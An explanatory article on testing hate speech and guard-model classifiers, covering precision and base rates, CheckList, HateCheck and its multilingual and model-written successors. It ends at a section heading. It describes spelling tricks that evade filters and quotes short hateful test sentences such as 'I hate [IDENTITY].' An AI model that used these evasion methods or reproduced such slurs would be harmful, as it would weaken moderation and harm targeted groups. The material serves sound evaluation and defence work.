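# Functional testing and adversarial red-teaming of content moderation classifiers

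## What does a moderation classifier do, and why is one accuracy figure not enough?

A content moderation classifier is a model that labels or scores text or images by whether they break a content policy, such as a social network's ban on hate speech. Platforms use classifiers because of the volume of content they handle. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Companies that offer AI models also run classifiers, called guard models, on users' prompts and the model's answers.

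Developers often summarise a moderation classifier's performance with a single figure, such as its accuracy on a set of labelled examples. That figure leaves out a lot, so researchers also use functional testing, which runs fixed sets of short cases that each test one ability, and red-teaming, which deliberately searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### From text to score to action

A moderation classifier takes in text and outputs a number. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its free moderation service, describes scores between 0 and 1 in 13 categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and near 0 in the other categories.

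Whoever runs a classifier that outputs scores must also choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts on a text. The guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and its developers suggest a threshold of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A prompt with a score of 50 therefore counts as unsafe under the first two settings and safe under the third. Any error figure for a classifier applies only at the threshold used to measure it.

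Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. *PinSieve* (2026), a triage system for low-quality content, has a simpler rule, under which items below a threshold pass automatically and the rest go to people. Staff also audit a sample of the items that passed. Without this audit, user complaints would be the only way to find out what the classifier had missed.

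When a classifier flags an exchange with an AI model, the usual action is to refuse the request or cut off the answer. This has to happen while the user waits, so the design depends partly on how much computation the classifier needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier can flag a lot, since a flag at that stage adds some computation but does not yet refuse anybody. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. In a trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, where the previous generation had refused 0.38%. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the score from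 the less computationally demanding classifier and uses a language model, which needs more computation, only for the uncertain scores between them.

OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as inputs to their own policy and not as automatic blocks, partly because an appropriate refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI also keeps upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that suits one version may need recalibrating for the next.

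### How to count the errors

Take 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. The classifier flags 120 posts, and 80 of those really are hateful.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Harmless content flagged as harmful | 40 posts, such as one that quotes an insult in order to condemn it |
| False negative | Harmful content let through | 20 posts, such as a threat with a misspelt key word |
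| Precision | Share of flagged content that is harmful | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of harmful content that the classifier flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless content that the classifier flags | 40 of 900, or 4.4% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the right label | 940 of 1,000, or 94% |

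The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that flagged nothing would get 90%. F1 is less misleading, since it drops to zero when recall does. But it gives precision and recall equal weight, which is seldom what people who run classifiers want. Raising the threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall. A platform that deletes posts automatically needs high precision, while one that sends every flag to a human reviewer can tolerate many false alarms if it has the staff.

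Published figures also need to be read with their denominators in mind. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure as the share of actioned content that broke the rules, which the company estimates by relabelling a sample. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and also that mistaken removals came to less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. Both figures describe the same errors, but the second sounds milder because it counts all content, nearly all of which is never a candidate for removal. The newest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. They cover software and human reviewers together, and precision doesn't measure how much harmful content stayed up.

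### Why rarity matters so much

Most harmful content is rare, so a classifier can have high recall and a low false positive rate and still be wrong most of the time when it flags something. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, their paper on OpenAI's moderation classifier, that 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, or 170 in a million. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would look excellent in most published comparisons. In a million prompts, it would catch 153 of the 170 hateful threats, but it would also flag about 10,000 prompts that contain no hateful threat. Only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

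In the table below, the classifier stays the same and only the share of harmful content changes. The middle row uses the share of hateful posts that *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found in random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022.

| Harmful share of a million items | Harmful items | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
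| 0.7% (tweets) | 7,000 | 6,300 | 9,930 | 39% |
| 0.017% (hateful threats in prompts) | 170 | 153 | 9,998 | 1.5% |

Accuracy in the last row is 99.0%. A program that let every prompt through would score higher, at 99.98%, while catching nothing. Markov and colleagues found a similar problem when they audited their human labellers. Agreement between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high simply because almost everything was harmless, so they switched to computing F1 on a small sample with a much higher share of likely violations.

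To reach 90% precision on hateful threats at the same recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0017%, or 17 wrong flags in a million prompts. Performance at strict thresholds therefore matters more in practice than average performance, and some guard models do badly there. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons in text before its verdict. The model gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves hardly any room to move a threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

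Human review can compensate for a classifier's low precision, but it requires moderators to read many posts. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how many for the best publicly available hate speech classifiers as of August 2024. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets posted on the day studied, which for English meant 5.1 million tweets. If they read 1%, they would have caught between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. The researchers acknowledge that platforms may do better with their private models and data.

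### What a held-out test set leaves out

Accuracy and F1 figures usually come from a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data, kept back for testing. A developer with 10,000 labelled tweets might train on 8,000, use 1,000 to tune settings and test on the last 1,000. Those last tweets were not used in training, so memorising the training examples does not improve the test score. But the same people collected and labelled all 10,000 tweets in the same way, so whatever they overlooked is missing from the test set too.

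*HateDay* reports that political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German tweets, and that in two-thirds of the languages and countries it was much more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets. A classifier that is poor at detecting political hate will lose little accuracy on a test set that contains hardly any. Across the twelve samples, Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did better where the datasets covered the groups that people attack (a correlation of 0.76), but they found no significant link with the number of labelled examples. Twelve is a small sample, but these results suggest that more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

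They compared the two settings using average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds. It was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision depends on how common the harmful class is. A classifier that ranked the tweets at random would score about 0.7%. The same caution applies to the classifiers' 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of functional tests. More than two-thirds of its English cases are hateful, so random ranking would score about 69%. This caveat doesn't affect the review load above, which comes directly from real tweets.

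Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, was often the best performer in that comparison, but its average precision in English fell from 58.9% on academic data to 10.1% on tweets. These figures are becoming outdated. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of service, and platforms have been moving to large language models. Meta credits these models with a fall in nudity on Facebook during the first half of 2026, though this is the company's own account and doesn't concern hate.

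The same mismatch between public data and real traffic affects guard models. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's users wrote much longer texts than the tweets and Wikipedia comments that fill public datasets. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples reached an average precision of 0.42 for hateful content on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic to the training data raised the average precision to 0.84.

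A classifier can also score well by reacting to keywords. If most sentences containing a certain word are hateful in both the training and test data, flagging every sentence with that word will usually give the right answer on the test. In OpenAI's training data, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, which probably explains why the classifier flagged the phrase on its own. Early versions also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets. They also could not tell hatred of black people from dislike of black cats. Such faults were not the rule, since when Markov and colleagues reduced examples to the few words that drove the score, they judged about 97% of those words to be truly unsafe. But a fault confined to the other 3% barely changes an average, so a held-out score is a poor way to find it.

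Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HateCheck*, trained two classifiers on two standard datasets of tweets. Each got a held-out macro F1 (the average of the F1 for hateful and for non-hateful content) of about 70 out of 100, a middling score that does not show where the errors lie. The two classifiers were right 13% and 12% of the time on harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

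### Who evades, and who gets blocked by mistake

Errors like these harm particular groups of people. Röttger and colleagues point out that a classifier that misreads reclaimed slurs (those a group has taken up for itself) penalises the communities that hate speech usually targets, and one that misreads counter speech hinders people who answer hate. EFF, an American digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's acknowledgement in January 2025 that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and cited reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Software faults can also cause errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. People can appeal, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that staff still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

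Some people benefit from a classifier's false negatives. Meta's examples include scam centres, covert influence operations from Russia, Iran and China, and advertisers of "nudify" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025 and over 344,000 nudify advertisers between November 2025 and January 2026. For guard models, the most serious worry is a user who wants help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues note that such adversaries typically develop new attacks once a defence has stopped the old ones. A held-out test set doesn't include these attempts to evade the classifier, because its contents were written before the classifier was in use.

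Functional testing checks for blind spots, such as counter speech, one at a time. A tester writes a set of short cases that share one expected label, such as harmless sentences that each negate a threat, and counts how many the classifier labels correctly. Because the cases stay fixed, a developer can compare two classifiers, or two versions of one, on the same ability.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as evaders and search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, often changing their attempts as they learn what gets through. The search follows no fixed list, so its result depends heavily on how skilled the searchers are and how long they search.

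## How is a functional test suite built, and what does it measure?

Functional testing, also called black-box testing, comes from software engineering. The tester decides in advance what a program should output for a given input, then runs the program and checks whether the output matches. Someone testing a calculator can check that 2 + 2 gives 4 without knowing its code. The method suits commercial moderation classifiers because outsiders can often send them text and read the score but can't inspect the model or its training data.

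### CheckList and its three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to models that process language. In its method, CheckList, the tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation or tolerance of typing errors, and the columns are three types of test. Much of the paper concerns sentiment analysis, which means classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral, and many of the test sentences are remarks about airlines.

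A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels, similar to the unit tests programmers write for small pieces of code. For example, a sentiment model should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. Google's commercial model got 54.2% of such sentences wrong, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%.

An invariance test changes a text in a way that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. One such test replaced Cuba with Canada in a tweet about flight destinations. Switching place names like this changed the Google model's prediction in 20.8% of cases, not counting shifts in probability of 0.1 or less.

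A directional expectation test changes a text in a way that should move the model's output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. When testers added negative phrases like this, the Google model's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

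Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled tweets. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but they isolate an ability much better than ordinary test data does. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with BERT, a Google language model that they had trained on film reviews. BERT was right on 91.5% of held-out review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of short sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". A review sentence containing "not" probably has other clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can label it correctly without handling the negation.

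CheckList uses templates to produce many test cases with little effort. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot, and the software generates every combination. The variety matters because a model may handle "didn't" correctly but fail on "can't say I".

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much the method helps testers. They split 18 people into three equal groups and gave them two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. People without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 faults worth investigating. Those who received a list of abilities to test found 5.5 such faults, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which helped people decide where to look. The quality of a test suite therefore depends largely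 on the choice of abilities.

### How the designers of HateCheck chose what to test

HateCheck consists of 29 functional tests for English hate speech classifiers. Each is a minimum functionality test, in which every case has the same expected label. Röttger and colleagues took the overall structure from CheckList but put more work into deciding which abilities matter for hate speech.

HateCheck's tests are based on earlier research, including taxonomies of abuse and analyses of classifiers' errors, and on interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate themselves. The interviewers asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system would be able to do, then turned recurring themes in the answers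 into abilities to test.

Several tests come directly from those interviews. Interviewees' most common concern was that systems flag counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful post to criticise it. One interviewee explained that, to avoid legal consequences, people phrase threats as statements about what "should" happen, and that opening with "I think that" gives a writer more latitude. Both phrasings became tests. Another interviewee described gay users who call themselves queer and then find their posts hidden.

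This produced 59 candidate abilities. The researchers kept the 29 that they could test with a single English text and for which the right label was broadly consistent across the interviews and the literature.

The restriction to single English texts excludes images, other languages and anything that depends on context. A reply such as "they all need to go" could refer to a minority or to a set of old chairs, depending on the conversation. The requirement of an agreed label excludes humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. One interviewee called this a value judgment. Requiring agreement means that a wrong answer on HateCheck is clearly wrong, but it also leaves the suite with fairly easy cases. A classifier's score is therefore little guide to how it would treat irony or an ambiguous joke.

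The labels also depend on how hate speech is defined. Röttger and colleagues define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protected groups are based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. "Artists are parasites to our society" and "I will hurt you" both count as non-hateful because neither targets a protected group. Many platforms would still want to remove the threat. If a developer's policy covers all threats, a good classifier should fail that test, and the developer should either ignore the result or change the label.

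### From a template to a score

Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful cases and 11 contain non-hateful ones. (Röttger's *Dataset Card for HateCheck* gives 19 and 11, a total of 30.) The hateful tests cover different ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs, rhetorical questions and altered spellings. The researchers tried to keep the tests from overlapping so that a failure can be traced to one cause. For example, slurs and general profanity have separate tests.

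The non-hateful tests are made of contrast cases, each written by changing a hateful sentence as little as possible to make it non-hateful. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants", and a sentence that calls a group scum becomes a complaint about people who call the group scum. Contrast cases are hard for a classifier that relies on keywords. If it flags every sentence containing "scum", it will correctly flag the insults that use the word but also wrongly flag the complaints. Non-hateful cases about an unrelated topic, such as the weather, would not expose this error.

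In the test file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, template number 1 is "I hate [IDENTITY]." Filling the slot with women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants gives cases 1 to 7, all labelled "hateful". These cases belong to F1, the test for strong negative emotions about a group. F1 has 140 cases, made by filling 20 templates with each of the seven groups. Perspective API labelled 138 of them correctly, a score of 98.6%.

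"I love [IDENTITY]." belongs to F19, the test for positive statements about a group. F19 has 189 cases, none of which should be flagged. Perspective flagged 87 of them, for a score of 54.0%. HateCheck scores the two tests separately, so a classifier gets credit for flagging "I hate immigrants" even if it also flags "I love immigrants". The file records which hateful case each contrast case came from, so a developer who wanted a stricter measure could count only the pairs where the classifier gets both cases right.

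Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually, for a total of 3,901. The cases average about nine words. Each template has seven versions, one per target group, which are almost identical and so aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. On test F1, getting a single template wrong for every group lowers a classifier's score by five percentage points. Small differences between two classifiers on one test therefore mean little, especially on small tests such as the one for harmless words that look like slurs, which has only 30 cases.

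Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five of them judging each case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

About 68% of the cases were hateful, so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). A kappa of 0.93 then means that two annotators agreed on roughly 97% of cases.

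Agreement is high partly because the sentences are short, the researchers had already left out disputed topics, and the annotators had practised applying the same definition on 100 cases. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, calls this prescriptive annotation, in which labellers apply a given rule and set aside their own views. The kappa shows that the cases fit the rule, as a functional test requires, but not that people in general agree about what is hateful.

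For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others from the same templates, because removing only the disputed ones would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. This removed 173 cases in total and left 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

### Why the total score misleads

Röttger and colleagues ran four classifiers through the suite. Two were BERT models they had trained on tweets, one using a dataset by Davidson and colleagues and the other a dataset by Founta and colleagues. The other two were commercial classifiers, Perspective, tested in December 2020, and Two Hat's moderation service SiftNinja, tested in January 2021. The results are old, and SiftNinja shut down in 2022, but they are still a good example of how to read such a suite.

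The last two rows of the table below, which Röttger added in his thesis, give the scores of a program that labels everything hateful and of one that labels nothing hateful.

| Accuracy (%) | Hateful cases | Non-hateful cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 76.6 |
| BERT, Davidson data | 75.5 | 36.0 | 63.2 |
| BERT, Founta data | 65.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 33.2 |
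| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 68.8 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 31.2 |

A program that flags everything would be useless on a real platform, but it gets 68.8% of HateCheck's cases right, a higher accuracy than three of the four classifiers tested. It scores that high only because 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a share that reflects how many templates the researchers wrote for each test.

Even the ranking of the models depends on the balance of hateful and non-hateful cases. Across all cases, the BERT model trained on Davidson's data beats the one trained on Founta's by three percentage points. If hateful and non-hateful cases counted equally, the Founta model would be slightly ahead, at 57.0% against 55.8%. Perspective would drop to 68.9%, and both artificial programs would score 50%.

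HateCheck's non-hateful cases can show which kinds of harmless post a classifier is at risk of flagging, but estimating its false positive rate on real users' posts requires a sample of those posts. Perspective mislabelled 51.8% of the non-hateful cases, but this does not mean it wrongly flagged half of all harmless posts, because the researchers chose sentences that resemble hate and most of what people write online does not.

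The results also depend on the threshold for counting a text as hateful. For Perspective and the BERT models, Röttger and colleagues used a score of 50% or more, because that is how they thought most people would use them. We can't tell from the published accuracies whether another threshold would have worked well on both hateful and non-hateful cases. For SiftNinja, which sorts text into "no", "mild", "bad" and "severe" hate, they counted every label except "no" as hateful, and it still missed 91% of the hateful cases.

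### Reading the tests in pairs

The score on a single test can mislead in the same way as the total. On harmless sentences that negate hate, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", SiftNinja scored 96.2% and Perspective scored 3.8%. SiftNinja scored well because it let nearly everything through, including 97.1% of the hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as the claim that a group's lives do not matter. The gap therefore doesn't show that SiftNinja handles negation better than Perspective. Röttger advises reading the score on any one test alongside the scores on the others for this reason.

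In the next table, each cell gives the accuracy on a hateful test, followed by the accuracy on a related harmless one.

| Hateful test / harmless test | Perspective | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity / harmless profanity | 100.0 / 98.0 | 82.9 / 99.0 | 72.9 / 100.0 | 1.4 / 100.0 |
| Strong dislike of a group / praise of a group | 98.6 / 54.0 | 88.6 / 21.7 | 90.7 / 52.9 | 7.9 / 100.0 |
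| Dehumanising insult / counter speech that quotes hate | 98.6 / 15.6 | 91.4 / 26.6 | 80.7 / 32.9 | 10.0 / 79.8 |
| Hate that negates something positive / negated hate | 96.4 / 3.8 | 85.0 / 12.8 | 60.7 / 12.0 | 2.9 / 96.2 |
| Hate with a slur / reclaimed slur | 66.0 / 28.4 | 60.4 / 39.5 | 41.0 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 18.5 |

Adding the two accuracies in each pair shows whether the classifier can tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones. If it cannot, it will flag both at the same rate, and the accuracies will add up to 100%. For example, a classifier that flags 70% of each gets 70% of the hateful sentences right and 30% of the harmless ones. A sum well above 100% means that it does distinguish them.

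On profanity, Perspective's accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences add up to 198, and both BERT models exceed 170. These classifiers had learned that swearing is not hate in itself. On negation, Perspective's sum is 100.2, about what it would get by ignoring the difference between hateful and harmless sentences. The Founta model's sum is 72.7, because it flagged 88% of the harmless sentences and 61% of the hateful ones. One plausible reason is that a harmless sentence denying that someone deserves to die contains a violent word, while a hateful one may contain only mild words.

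Perspective did nearly as badly on counter speech. It correctly classified 15.6% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it and 18.4% of those that refer to it without quoting. It was somewhat better than chance at separating quoted insults from plain ones, but a platform that removed the posts it flagged would also have removed most of the test's counter speech.

None of the four classifiers could separate hateful from reclaimed slurs, though this comparison is rougher because the two tests use different sets of words. In the reclaimed test, scores for individual words were close to all or nothing. SiftNinja got every reclaimed use of one word right and every use of the other four wrong, for an average of 18.5%. Perspective was right on 80% of the cases with "queer" and on none of the cases with three of the other words. A developer who saw only the average would not know that the errors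 were concentrated in particular words. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied at least partly on simple rules such as "slurs are hateful".

A low score identifies a fault, but a high score shows only that this particular fault did not appear. The researchers call this limit negative predictive power, and it is a reason to interpret high scores more cautiously than low ones.

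### Gaps between target groups

HateCheck's templates produce the same 421 cases for each of seven groups, changing only the group's name, so HateCheck can also show whether a classifier treats groups differently. This resembles CheckList's invariance tests.

The BERT model trained on Davidson's data was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and 69.1% to 73.9% of those about each of the other six groups. The Founta model was weakest on disabled people, at 37.1%, followed by women at 52.3% and immigrants at 58.9%, and scored 69.4% to 74.3% on the remaining four groups. Perspective scored within about a point of 80% on all seven groups. SiftNinja was also fairly even, at 23.0% to 27.6%, but only because it missed most hate against all of them. These figures combine hateful and non-hateful sentences, so they don't show how much of each gap came from missed abuse and how much from wrong flags.

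The two BERT models had different weaknesses that their nearly identical held-out scores did not reveal. On neutral sentences that mention a group, such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]", one scored 20.6% and the other 58.7%.

A functional test can't show where a fault comes from, since the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. Here, the two models share the same architecture but have different training data, so the data is the likely source of the differences between them. Both models failed on negated hate, which could be due to gaps that the datasets share or to a limit of the architecture. The researchers suggest training on more examples of whatever a classifier gets wrong, though they warn that the extra data could introduce new biases.

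### The spelling tests

Five of the 18 hateful tests, F25 to F29, alter the spelling of hateful sentences, and the correct label for every case is still "hateful". Some people misspell by accident and others do it to get past a filter. Interviewees had seen users drop letters, add spaces and replace letters with numbers.

| Accuracy (%) on hateful cases | Perspective | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | SiftNinja |
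|---|---|---|---|---|
| F25: neighbouring letters swapped | 88.7 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 11.3 |
| F26: letters missing | 74.3 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| F27: spaces between words missing | 80.1 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| F28: spaces added inside words | 74.0 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 22.5 |
| F29: numbers in place of letters | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 16.2 |

Perspective scored above 95% on 11 of the 18 hateful tests. The seven exceptions were the five spelling tests, the test for slurs, and the test for implicit insults, on which it scored 85.0%. It could recognise openly stated hate in standard spelling, but missed between a tenth and a third of it when the spelling changed. The BERT models missed more, particularly when spaces broke up a word.

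HateCheck's tests of altered spellings come closest, among all its tests, to imitating someone who wants to evade a classifier. But the researchers chose the spellings in advance, without looking at how any particular classifier responded. A person trying to get a post through can change it again after each failure and combine several alterations, whereas HateCheck mostly tests one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise list worst-case security problems among the things CheckList cannot test directly.

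## What have functional tests found in other languages and in newer classifiers?

Since HateCheck appeared, researchers have written similar test suites for more than a dozen other languages and tested more commercial services, general-purpose language models and guard models. Some of the old faults are now less common. Newer language models are much better than Perspective was at recognising negated hate as harmless, but those with published scores still flag most counter speech.

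### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, commissioned the work. The suites contain 36,582 cases, about 70% of them hateful. For each language, one native speaker with experience of hate speech research or annotation wrote the cases, starting from the English versions but adapting idioms, slurs and swear words instead of translating them literally.

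Each language has 27 tests, except Mandarin, which has 25. The researchers dropped HateCheck's tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They also rewrote the spelling tests for other scripts. One Arabic test uses Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin characters, and one Mandarin test replaces characters with their romanised spelling. Grammar complicated the templates, since German needs "der Jude" for a subject and "den Juden" for an object. Women are a target group in all ten suites, lower-caste people only in Hindi, and indigenous people only in Spanish and Portuguese.

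To try out the suites, Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with no labelled examples in the other seven languages. On held-out tweets, its macro F1 was 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese. On the functional tests, its scores in those languages were nearly equal, at 69.5, 69.6 and 68.5, so the higher Spanish score on held-out tweets was probably due more to the Spanish dataset than to better performance in Spanish. Functional test scores across all ten languages ranged from 58.1 in Hindi to 71.5 in Mandarin.

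The F1 for hateful cases alone is higher, at 76.1 to 83.5, but a program that flagged everything would get about 82. The harmless cases are more informative, so each cell below gives the model's accuracy on a hateful test, followed by its accuracy on a related harmless one.

| Hateful test / harmless test | Hindi | Arabic | French | Italian | Mandarin | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity / harmless profanity | 80.0 / 57.0 | 94.3 / 61.0 | 91.0 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 79.0 | 97.1 / 74.0 | 79.3 / 92.0 |
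| Strong dislike of a group / praise of a group | 75.0 / 40.0 | 82.9 / 47.6 | 82.1 / 56.0 | 75.0 / 81.4 | 76.4 / 75.7 | 67.9 / 73.8 |
| Dehumanising insult / counter speech that quotes hate | 82.9 / 17.1 | 92.9 / 10.3 | 92.1 / 22.8 | 95.0 / 37.9 | 97.9 / 43.9 | 87.9 / 61.4 |
| Hate that negates something positive / negated hate | 87.9 / 10.0 | 89.3 / 17.9 | 72.1 / 27.9 | 72.9 / 33.6 | 72.1 / 43.6 | 65.0 / 35.0 |

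On negation, the model's accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences add up to between 98 and 116 in all ten languages. Random guessing would give about 100, so the model barely distinguished the two, much like Perspective in English. On counter speech, the sum varies more, from 100 in Hindi to 149 in Polish. The faults that HateCheck found in English therefore also appear in other languages, but their severity depends on the language.

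The model also flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Polish and Spanish. It missed more than half of the Spanish sentences with slurs, even though Spanish was one of its training languages. A platform that used it would need a different threshold for each language, and even then some groups would get less protection than others. In French, for example, macro F1 was 70.9 on cases about women and 56.4 on the same sentences about gay people.

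### Suites for Southeast Asia

Multilingual HateCheck covers few of the languages spoken in Southeast Asia, so a group of researchers built suites for the region. *SGHateCheck* (2024) has 21 to 28 tests for each of Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of the English templates, and native speakers selected or edited them. The final 13,579 cases are those on which three native speakers agreed unanimously.

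Ng and colleagues ran twelve language models on both sets of suites. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 in all eight languages, from 80.2 in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. The lowest score was 53.8, from the open model Pangea on Tagalog, a language missing from its multilingual training data. The models did well on threats, slurs and other explicit hate. They did worst on counter speech and also did poorly on negated hate. Further training on social media posts helped the open models with counter speech in several languages, but many of them still got more than half of the counter speech cases wrong.

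### Cases written by a language model

HateCheck's templates repeat the same sentences for every group, but real abuse often concerns crime when it targets immigrants and sexuality when it targets trans people. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) instead used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to write the test cases. They wrote an instruction for each of the 24 HateCheck tests that don't involve spelling, sometimes added an example, and requested 40 messages for each combination of test and target group.

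GPT-3.5 didn't always follow the instructions, so its 5,874 messages were filtered with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether a text implies a given statement. For negated hate, the software first tested whether the message implied the statement "That text contains a negation." It then deleted the negating words and tested whether the remaining text was hate speech against the group. A message had to pass both tests. "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed because it contains no negation. In total, 4,731 messages passed the filtering.

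The new cases are more varied than HateCheck's. They score 0.59 on a measure of how much cases repeat each other's four-word sequences, compared with 0.76 for HateCheck. Jin and colleagues also argue that the new cases are more natural, because GPT-2, an older language model, predicted their wording more easily. This is weak evidence, since text from one language model tends to be predictable to another.

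The labels are less certain, however. Annotators checked the messages about trans people and those about no protected group, and agreed with the intended label for 92.7% of those that passed the filter. If about one label in 14 is doubtful, small differences between good classifiers mean little. An expert judged that 88.6% of the messages tested the intended ability, but crowd workers asked the same question agreed with each other hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.05).

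GPT-3.5 struggled most with writing test messages that relied on double meanings. Its first example of a harmless word that resembles a slur was "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!", and its first example of a reclaimed slur was a proud statement with no slur in it. The suite also labels another message harmless even though it calls for the eradication of heterosexuals and HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers sexual orientation.

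Even so, the new cases exposed faults that HateCheck had missed. Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, on both suites. It was less accurate on the model-written cases in 10 of the 13 hateful tests, by up to 30 percentage points. Many of the messages it missed, such as one asking why women bother with education and careers, contained no slur or swear word. But HateCheck's cases were harder in 7 of the 11 harmless tests. That makes sense if HateBERT relies on keywords, because HateCheck's harmless sentences deliberately reuse hateful wording.

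Ng and colleagues also used a language model to write 19,802 cases for their four languages, and had similar trouble controlling what each case tested. Native speakers checked samples from all eight Southeast Asian suites and gave the model-written cases average scores of only 0.44 to 0.70 out of 1 for matching the intended test. Such cases can still reveal a classifier's mistakes, but they are less useful for identifying which ability is at fault.

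### Commercial moderation services

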